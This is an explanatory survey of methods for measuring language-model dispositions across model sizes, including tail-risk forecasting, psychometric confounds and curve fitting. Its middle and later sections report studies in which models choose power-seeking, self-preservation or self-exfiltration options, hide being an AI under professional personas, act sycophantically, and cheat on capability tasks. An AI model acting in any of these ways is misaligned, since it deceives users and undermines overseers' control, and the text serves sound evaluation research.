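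Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. After reducing each questionnaire to one score, they found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation between models, while the next explained 12.0%. Models that scored high on the first component were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. Scores on a standard empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with this component, so a scaling curve for "empathy" could mostly reflect how readily models claim to have feelings. But human ratings of the items, including their inner-life content and social desirability, explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the component, so this interpretation is partial.

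Some of these biases may change with scale. The 25-model paper cites evidence that models shift toward socially desirable answers as they see more of a questionnaire, and that the shift grows with capability. This would make larger models seem more agreeable and less neurotic than smaller ones even if they all behaved the same.

Behavioral tests don't necessarily have a clearer structure. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks, the contextual-harm factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Scoring the same answers with a judge model would help settle this.

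### Where the item parameters come from

Researchers can estimate item parameters from the answers of many models, but there are far fewer models than human test-takers. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a prior, which pulls extreme estimates toward typical values, raised this to 68%. In simulations from *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items improved the estimates of the models' traits, but improving the item estimates required more models.

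With few models, it may be better to give every item the same discrimination. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used 12 models, and this simpler version did better on 21 of 25 benchmarks under a criterion that penalizes complexity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used many more models and rejected the simpler version on all eight of their benchmarks. The two results are compatible if 12 models are too few to detect differences in discrimination.

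Using probabilities instead of single answers also helps calibrate the items. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, two models were enough for calibration, but each probability had a standard error of only 0.01. Estimating a true probability of 0.3 that precisely would take about 2,100 samples per prompt.

Models are often related, too. Four of the ten open models in the steering experiment are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on the outputs of other models. If related models share quirks, a sample of 50 models contains less information than 50 independent models would.

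Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid these problems by having GPT-4.1 set the limits, which lets them estimate each model's trait separately. The results then depend on how accurate those limits are. If GPT-4.1 places every limit one level too high, all traits shift by about one level and the slope hardly changes. Uneven errors could change the shape of the curve, because the estimates for models at different trait levels depend on different items. One could check the limits for a sample of items by steering several models along the scale and measuring where their success rate falls to 50%.

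### Success and behavior

The two-sided model uses only whether an answer was right. A language model that fails a bet may be too cautious, too reckless or unable to compare the options, but it gets the same score in each case.

Inability is a particular problem for the smallest models in a ladder. Suppose a very small model guesses at random on three-option items and succeeds a third of the time. With equal numbers of the battery's six types of item and a base slope of 1, its most likely trait value is about 3 or −3, and chance determines which. If the estimated trait starts at an extreme and moves toward zero as models get larger, the reason could therefore be only that larger models understand the questions.

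Recording which option the model chose avoids much of this. Each item in the battery has a correct option, one that expresses the bias, and a distractor that is wrong for another reason. When a biased model fails, it should mostly choose the biased option, while a guessing model will choose the distractor about a third of the time. Researchers can report how often each model chooses the distractor and leave out models that do so often.

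Recording the direction of each choice may also make the two-sided model unnecessary. The chance of choosing a riskier option should fall steadily as risk aversion rises, even though the chance of choosing the best option rises and then falls. Every range in the battery reaches one end of the scale, so each item detects either too much of a propensity or too little. A researcher could code each answer by its direction, reverse the scoring of half the items and fit an ordinary 2PL model. The two-sided model is still useful for predicting success, or when the available data record only whether answers were right or wrong.

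## Estimating rare behaviors

A model that shows a behavior in none of 1,000 test trials may still show it often in deployment. If the true rate is R, the chance of seeing no occurrences in n independent trials is (1 − R)^n, which is about 5% when R is 3/n. After zero occurrences in n trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate therefore runs from 0 to about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 trials the upper limit is 0.3%, which would mean three million occurrences in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one occurrence in a billion uses would take about three billion trials with no occurrences.

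If a behavior never appears in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n, assuming the trials are independent. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts make 1,000 answers, but if the model always shows the behavior on some prompts and never on the rest, the extra answers to each prompt add no information. In that case n is 100, and the limit is 3% rather than 0.3%.

If a behavior never appears in tests of models of different sizes, its true rate could still be rising, falling or flat with scale. Suppose the rate rises from one in a million in the smallest model to one in a thousand in the largest. Even the largest model has a 37% chance of never showing the behavior in 1,000 trials.

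### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Jones and colleagues get more out of the same prompts by measuring how close each one comes to producing the behavior. Two prompts that both yield a harmless answer may have a p(x) of one in a trillion and one in a thousand. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate p(x) for each of m test prompts, from token probabilities or by repeated sampling.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
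3. Rank the scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, meaning the share of all prompts that score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The result is a forecast of Q(n), the probability p(x) reached by only the top 1/n of prompts. It also serves as a forecast of the highest p(x) among n deployment prompts.

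The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is nearly linear in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of compute. Drawing more queries in search of a high p(x) is a little like optimizing for longer. The analogy is loose, so the main test of the line is whether its forecasts are accurate.

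### A worked example

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 prompts, the top 1% begins at p = 0.000001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.0001. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On the fitted line, it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Share of prompts | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
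| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| Top 0.0001% | 2.7 | 0.065 | Forecast |

A line through ln p itself would multiply p by 100 at every step and reach an impossible probability of 100 in the last row. Taking the logarithm twice prevents this. The forecast is a power law of the same form as the one for loss, with the number of prompts in place of compute:

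−ln Q(n) = 13.8 × (n/100)^(−0.176)

If the line held all the way, the top 1% of prompts alone would produce the behavior about 1,300 times in a billion uses.

The formula that Jones and colleagues print for this step contains a sign error. Setting S = 1/n in the fitted line gives −ln n = aψ + b, so the score should be

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the formula for the score as −(ln n − b)/a, but it should be −(ln n + b)/a. This is probably a misprint, since the line above it in the derivation is right. In the example, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. For the top 0.01%, the correct formula gives a score of −1.81 and a probability of 0.002, while the printed one gives 5.06 and 0.99. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

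### Accuracy on dangerous requests

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

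The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p(x) above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest p(x) were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

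For safety decisions, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line underestimated the highest p(x) 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries also reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, but barely improved the baseline.

### Power-seeking and other misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues also tested power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights or important information elsewhere. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. It also wrote 107 two-option questions, 41 of them on power-seeking. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyze data for existing policies or create new ones. Here p(x) is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet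 picks the misaligned option under system prompt x.

The average error for the highest p(x) was 0.06 orders of magnitude, against 0.12 for the baseline. Some of this accuracy probably comes from high probabilities, because a forecast of 0.6 cannot be too low by more than a factor of 1.7. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, the error was 0.19, against 0.28 for the baseline. The advantage was much larger for the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned option, where the error was 1.05, against 4.10 for the baseline. But when the researchers combined answers across sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate at forecasting the highest value.

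These errors cover all three traits together, so they do not show how well the method works for power-seeking alone. A model's choice of an option in a short synthetic question is also weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

### Ten points and missing kinds of prompts

Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from only ten scores has a relative standard error of at least about a third. In the worked example, this error turns the forecast of 0.017 for the top 0.001% into a range of roughly 0.005 to 0.044, even if the value for the top 0.1% is exact. Using more scores reduces the error but brings in less extreme prompts, where the line may curve.

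Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into noise from the ranks of the highest scores, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of prompts that the test set lacks. They demonstrate the last problem with a small Qwen model that has to keep a password secret. Attacks optimized against the model make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to its scores describes only the milder prompts. Fitting a better curve will not fix this if the scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

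A change in the prompt distribution can also make the forecast much worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, the squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail. The forecast can therefore be wrong even if the test prompts resemble deployment prompts on average.

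Realistic test conversations can work well for estimating the rates of behaviors common enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers 20 categories of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 and reports forecasts generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this approach loses resolution as events become rarer.

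Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until its tail follows the line. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. On real user prompts, their first attempt turned many replies into asterisks, and a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Such training may help a developer who is about to release a model, but it can't be used to measure a model's existing dispositions because it changes the model.

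### From proxy outputs to the behavior itself

In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing dangerous information. This takes a single pass through the model but misses answers that give the same information in different words. As a check, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest p(x) from the test. A keyword is still a proxy, since it can appear in a harmless answer.

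Sampling becomes expensive when p(x) is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost with importance sampling. The researchers change a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the unsafe version)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.1. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that they contain no harmful ones. In the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

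These estimates can also vary greatly with the wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest probability was 19%. A test set with one wording per request could miss most of the risk.

The judge's errors matter more as the behavior gets rarer. At a true rate of one in 100,000, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. People should therefore check the flagged answers, or at least a random sample of them.

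Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, which avoids the need for weights. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If each of four stages keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the final responses reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1^4 × 0.3, or 0.00003. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive responses from 12 models. The prompts are strings of tokens drawn from a mathematically defined distribution, so the same distribution can be used for every model. However, the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

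### Comparing tails across a model ladder

Jones and colleagues use the term "scaling law" for a relationship whose horizontal axis is the number of queries to one fixed model. It predicts what happens when more people use that model, but not how a larger model would behave. To study the effect of model size, a researcher would have to fit the tail separately for each model size and see how the fits change.

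The tail slope could be informative. Suppose two models both reach p = 0.0001 at the top 0.1% of prompts, but with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, −ln p falls by a factor of 1.2 for the first model and 1.5 for the second. The forecast p at the top 0.001% is then 0.0017 for the first and 0.017 for the second. The slope also avoids one of the distortions that affect log-odds. If a model's −ln p doubles on every prompt, all its scores shift by the same amount, so the slope does not change.

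Noise is the main obstacle. With ten scores per model and independent errors, factors of 1.2 and 1.5 differ by only about 1.5 standard errors. Using the 100 highest-scoring prompts out of 10,000 would increase the difference to about five standard errors, provided the tail is straight across all 100 scores.

There is little direct evidence on how reliable such comparisons are. The closest comes from Jones and colleagues, who used fitted tails to predict whether a cheap or an expensive model would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer, and in 79% of cases where the true difference exceeded a factor of 100. But their experiment compared two sources of queries, while a ladder would compare models answering the same queries.

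Forecast errors can also differ between models. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, testing 11 models on real user prompts marked as toxic. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. The table shows the median shortfall at each model's worst deployment size.

| Qwen3 model | Actual ÷ forecast | Gemma 3 model | Actual ÷ forecast |
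|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

The shortfall doesn't change steadily with model size in either family. But it is nearly fifty times larger for the 27B Gemma model than for the 1B, so a curve fitted to the forecasts could badly understate any rise in risk with model size. The exact comparison is uncertain because the worst deployment size differs between models.

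*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) is a precedent for fitting tails model by model. For each Pythia model, it fitted the distribution of success rates on 128 math problems, though it focused on the lower tail, which contains the problems a model almost never solves.

For a ladder of model sizes, plotting a quantile that the test can measure directly, such as the top 0.1% of 10,000 prompts, is safer than plotting an extrapolated value. Every model should get the same prompts. A second plot can show the tail slope, with error bars from resampling the prompts. Before using extrapolated values, the researcher should fit each model's tail on a small part of the prompts and check the forecast against the rest. If the forecast errors change with model size, the extrapolated curve will have the wrong slope.

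## Fitting the curve across models and checking it

After measuring a disposition in each model, a researcher has to decide which models to include, what to plot the disposition against and which formula to fit. The best-known curve of this kind shows sycophancy rising with model size. A later test on other models gave a different result, and nobody has fully explained why.

### The disputed sycophancy curve

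Perez and colleagues described a user with known views to each model, then had the user ask about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. They counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that matched the user's views. Larger models did this more often. Base models did it about as often as models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly.

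The result for base models was surprising because the prompt gave almost no information about the assistant beyond labeling the two speakers as human and assistant, so a base model had no obvious reason to expect them to agree. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned this from online discussions between people with similar views.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, describe a re-test from 2023 that put the research questions to OpenAI's models. Its first run gave the following rates of agreement with the user, where 50% means no preference:

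| Model | Type | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base, smaller | 48% |
| davinci | Base, larger | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base, larger | 57% |
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned | 60% |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | 93% |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | 95% |

In a cleaner rerun, davinci scored 53.7% and davinci-002, a newer base model, scored 53.5%. The base models were therefore barely sycophantic at any size.

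The different results don't seem to come from how the answers were scored. The re-test averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues counted the questions on which that answer was more likely. A model that gives the agreeing answer a 55% probability on every question scores 55% on the first measure and 100% on the second, but switching the re-test to the count gave very similar results. The original prompts also ended with a phrase such as "I believe the best answer is." Adding it moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, too little to explain the difference in results. Some readers suspected that the original base models had already had some training as assistants, but one of the researchers denied this.

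That leaves differences between the models, such as their pretraining data. Yao and colleagues cite further evidence that sycophancy rises with model size. Google's base PaLM models were sycophantic at 62 billion parameters and above, and the larger models were more sycophantic.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, give a reason to suspect the data. They tested 741 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 30 model lineages. In each test, they supplied the assistant's first verdict on a moral question and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model switched its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until instruction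 tuning began, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Two models can thus both count as base models and still differ greatly in sycophancy. These models are much newer than those in the dispute, so the data explanation is plausible but unproven.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the wider disagreement comes from using one word for two behaviors. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. A claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B," moved every base model toward that answer. Part of this shift was priming, since just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. When the user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every instruction-tuned version gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

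This distinction can reconcile many studies, but not the original curve with its re-test, because both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt. Yao and colleagues also tested base models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that claims shifted their answers about as much as those of smaller models. This is some evidence against a general rise with size, although the questions were about facts, not opinions.

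### Choosing the models

The models used to fit a scaling curve should differ in size and as little else as possible. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends at least five sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Pythia meets this standard. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but its architecture and pretraining settings vary somewhat between sizes.

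The number of models matters because models scatter around any trend for reasons other than size. If σ is the standard deviation of that scatter, the 95% margin of error on the slope is

t × σ / √S

S is the spread of the sizes, as in the earlier formula for wording effects, and t comes from Student's t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are models. For evenly spaced sizes over two orders of magnitude and a scatter of 3 percentage points, the margins are:

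| Number of models | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the slope, in points per tenfold size | ±27 | ±6.0 | ±4.4 | ±3.4 |

Fitting a curve to three models is close to useless. With five models, a researcher can detect a slope of 10 points but not 5 points, however many prompts they use.

The smallest models also have to be capable of showing the behavior. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 on 100 hard math problems with hints toward a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 never showed sycophancy, while GPT-5.1 did on 8%. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24–32% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to GPT-3.5 being unable to construct a plausible path to the wrong answer on the hard problems. If so, a curve based on those problems would rise from zero because larger models are more capable.

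Mixing models from many developers creates a different problem, which *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) illustrates. The study told 16 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician. It asked each model four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge, and used a judge model to check whether the model acknowledged being an AI. Without a professional role, the models acknowledged it in at least 99.8% of answers. With a professional role, they acknowledged it in 36.2% of answers on average, and the rate for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%.

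Size explained little of this variation. Diep started with a regression that included only the role and the question. Adding parameter count improved an adjusted measure of fit by 0.012, while adding the identity of the model instead improved it by 0.380. Among models with 10 to 30 billion parameters, disclosure rates differed by as much as 57 points. For the neurosurgeon role, adding one sentence that told the model to answer honestly about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%.

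The comparison slightly favors model identity over size, because a model's identity includes its size along with everything else about it. But the gap is so large that a buyer would have little reason to expect more disclosure from a bigger model. Whether size matters within one recipe is a separate question, and Diep says the study is not a controlled scaling experiment. The rank correlation between size and disclosure was 0.24, and with 16 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7.

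A pooled curve can hide a trend that holds within every family. Suppose two developers each release two models:

| Developer | 4B | 40B | 400B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | — |
| B | — | 20% | 30% |

Within each family, the rate rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in size. A single line through all four models is flat because developer B makes larger models and also trains them to show the behavior less. Fitting a separate intercept for each family and a shared slope corrects for this. It requires at least two model sizes per family, and preferably many more.

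A related problem affects Amin's claim that scaling first harms and then helps truthfulness. Amin compares a correlation of −0.989 within Pythia with one above 0.78 among larger Llama, Falcon and OPT models. The two groups differ in developer as well as size, so this comparison cannot show that size reverses the relationship.

### The most controlled attempt

Held and colleagues avoided these confounds by training their 255 models themselves, 85 on each of three corpora. CommonPile contains permissively licensed text, DCLM Baseline contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with synthetic rephrasings. For each compute budget between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, they tried several ways to split the compute between model size and training data and used the best one for the scaling curve.

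Their main interest was in whether scale widens or narrows the gap between two kinds of test. If the errors on both follow power laws, their ratio does too:

G(F) = (α₁F^(−β₁)) / (α₂F^(−β₂)) = (α₁/α₂) × F^(β₂ − β₁)

Here test 2 is the baseline, and test 1 is compared with it. The ratio α₁/α₂ sets the starting gap, and the exponent β₂ − β₁ determines how the gap changes with compute. A negative exponent means models improve faster on test 1. Held and colleagues call this a relative scaling law and fit it directly to the ratios. They interpret the exponent only if its sign is significant at the 5% level in a resampling test.

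Their results on exam questions give a simple example. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56, and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03 as compute grew a hundredfold, which gives an exponent of about −0.048. Extrapolating this line is risky because the ratio reaches 1 at about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, just beyond the largest budget, and then keeps falling, so the humanities questions would become steadily easier than the science ones. That could happen, but the gap is at least as likely to close and stay closed.

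Held and colleagues applied the same approach to their five clusters of AI-risk statements. On all three corpora, agreement rose with compute for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. The other two clusters had these slopes, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute:

| Corpus | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
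| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

The direction is reassuring and fairly consistent, but the slopes are tiny. Even the steepest would lower agreement by only about 2.3 points after a millionfold increase in compute. The slope for incorrigibility also depends heavily on the corpus, which a study with only one corpus could not show.

Scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to self-improvement on every corpus. This doesn't show that either became less likely in absolute terms, because the ratio also falls if only self-improvement becomes more likely. For example, if agreement with scheming stays at 40% while agreement with self-improvement rises from 50% to 55%, the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

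How the statements are grouped also matters. The self-improvement cluster includes a desire to grow more intelligent against the creators' wishes, which could just as well count as incorrigibility. Moving it might change the slopes of both clusters. Publishing a separate slope for each of the 28 behaviors would show how much the results depend on the grouping.

A base model that agrees with "I would like to be more intelligent" is predicting that a speaker in this kind of text would probably say so. Larger models may simply be better at predicting what people, or AI characters in fiction, tend to say. Measuring the tendency to agree is still useful because developers build assistants from base models and may have to train it away. But agreement doesn't show that the model would pursue more intelligence if it had the chance, and a model that disagrees with every statement about scheming could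 still deceive someone during a task.

Held and colleagues leave the effects of post-training to future work, but those effects could easily be larger than the trends they found. Huang and Cai found that, across 29 lineages, the tendency to give in to a user's opposing opinion typically rose or fell by 0.11 between the base model and the released one. Their measure differs from agreement with risk statements, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but a flat curve for base models is not enough to predict a flat curve for assistants.

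### Choosing the horizontal axis

Parameter count is the easiest axis to use for open models, but it ignores training data. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens and one with 70 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens both used about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, yet they are almost a factor of nine apart on a parameter axis. Parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Diep counted all the parameters in these models.

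Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data, so two models with the same compute can differ in both. Held and colleagues compared losses on American English with losses on other national varieties, such as Nigerian and Canadian English. The gaps between varieties changed when they increased model size and kept the amount of data fixed, but when they trained one model size on more data, all varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost the same. If dispositions work similarly, a curve fitted against compute will describe only models that divide their compute between size and data in the same way.

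With enough variation in both, a researcher can fit separate slopes for model size N and training tokens D:

log-odds = a + b log N + c log D

If training data grows in proportion to model size across a series of models, the fit cannot separate the slope for size from the slope for data, so researchers should report that size and data increased together.

Developers of closed models often publish neither number. Researchers can then use a capability index, which places models on one scale according to their test results. An index is also useful for studying whether more capable models behave differently, regardless of how they became more capable. However, the disposition under study may affect the index.

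METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated one model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the model's position shifts by about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

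This can change a slope greatly. Suppose an earlier model has a time horizon of 5 hours and cheats in 10% of its runs, while this model cheats in 30%. The cheating rate then rises by 56 percentage points per tenfold increase in time horizon if this model's horizon is 11.3 hours, by 17 points if it is 71 hours, and by less than 12 points if it is over 270 hours. If successful cheating counts as success, models that cheat more also get longer measured time horizons, which can create an upward trend among models with the same underlying ability.

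Dispositions other than cheating can also affect a capability score. A model that refuses many requests or admits when it is unsure may lose points on a benchmark that rewards every correct guess. The best protection is an index based on tests where the disposition cannot appear. Otherwise, researchers should calculate the index under each reasonable scoring rule and check whether the slope persists. Canale recommends plotting results against parameters, compute and a capability score, which is a sensible check when all three are available.

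### Choosing the formula

For a rate, a straight line in log-odds against the logarithm of size is a good default:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

It has only two parameters, and its predictions stay between 0 and 1. A rising power law fitted to the rate itself will eventually exceed 100%.

A power law can still suit a quantity that falls toward zero, but many behaviors may level off above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the estimated floor can distort the exponent. Suppose a behavior falls toward a floor of 5%, with rates of 25%, 11.3% and 7% at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. A power law fitted to these rates without a floor predicts 3.5% at a trillion parameters, while the true curve gives 5.6%. Adding a floor to the formula would correct this error, but three models can't show whether a three-parameter formula is right, because it can fit all three rates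 exactly.

Fits to small models can also underestimate problems that grow with scale. Canale proves that if a total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, its slope on logarithmic axes rises with scale, because the fastest-growing part makes up an increasing share of the total. For example, if a fixed safety audit finds 10N^0.2 ordinary failures and 0.1N serious ones in a model with N billion parameters, the totals are 10.1, 16.8 and 35.1 for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. A single power law fitted to these totals predicts about 63 failures at a trillion parameters, but the true total is 140. The result doesn't apply directly to rates, which level off near 100%, but it is a good reason to fit separate curves for behaviors that may grow at different speeds.

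Canale's own pilot may show this pattern. It measured the compute needed to train a behavior down to a target level, rather than how often the behavior occurs. On Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with parameter count N as N^0.48, or about threefold for each tenfold increase in size. But the slopes between neighboring sizes rose toward 1 at the top of the range, and a slope of 1 would mean that compute grows in proportion to model size. Reporting these local slopes next to the overall fit requires no extra experiments.

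Fitting a curve that changes direction takes far more data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares its own formula for loss with five established ones. Among those five, only a power law with breakpoints can follow a curve that falls and then rises. With one breakpoint, that power law has six parameters, so five models are too few to determine it. If the smaller and larger halves of a short ladder of models seem to have opposite slopes, it is better to report the individual points than to fit a curve through them.

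### Testing the fit

The researcher should fix the formula, axis, models and prompts before seeing the results, and preferably publish the plan. Otherwise, with several dispositions, axes and formulas to choose from, the researcher may find an impressive fit by chance. The plan should also cover how to treat zero counts and which models to exclude. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the papers often leave out details needed to reproduce the fit. Analysis code was available for only 19 of 42 papers.

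The most direct way to test the curve is to fit it to the smaller models and predict the largest. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this for loss, and also recommends checking the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the curve. If the residuals from a straight-line fit are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a straight line is probably wrong. *Practical Scaling Laws* keeps all results with the same model size or data size on the same side of the split between fitted and held-out data. Researchers with several training runs of one size should likewise hold them all out together, since a prediction for a size already in the fit is not an extrapolation.

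This test is easy to pass when the line is fitted to only a few models. Suppose four models with evenly spaced sizes show rates of about 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, with a scatter of 3 percentage points around the fitted line, and the line predicts 40% for a fifth model at the next size up. The 95% prediction interval is roughly 20% to 60%, so a wide range of results would agree with the forecast.

It is more informative to compare the forecast with a flat line, which predicts the average of the first four models, 27.5%. If the fifth model shows the behavior 39% of the time, the sloped line misses by 1 point and the flat one by 11.5. If the rate is 33%, the sloped line misses by 7 points and the flat one by 5.5, so the slope has made the prediction worse. Either line can come closer by luck on a single held-out model, so it helps to repeat the comparison for other dispositions or model families.

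Failing to find a slope doesn't establish that the curve is flat. Canale suggests deciding in advance how small a slope has to be to count as negligible. If that limit is 1 point per tenfold increase in size, an interval for the slope from −0.4 to 0.6 supports a flat curve, while one from −1 to 5 is inconclusive. Diep's wide interval for the correlation between size and disclosure is similarly inconclusive.

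The error bars should reflect variation between models as well as prompts, so Canale recommends resampling the model sizes too. The usual method is to draw models at random with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this many times. With five models, however, about 10% of these samples contain only one or two different models, which makes the intervals unreliable. The formula with Student's t distribution is safer when there are few models. Leaving out each model in turn and reporting the range of slopes also helps.

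Canale's estimated exponent for sycophancy fell from 0.89 to 0.83 when two more training runs at 72 billion parameters were added. When the study was repeated on Qwen3 models, the result for stated dispositions depended on the smallest model. Before trusting a data point that affects the fit this much, a researcher should check that the test items measure the same thing in small and large models.

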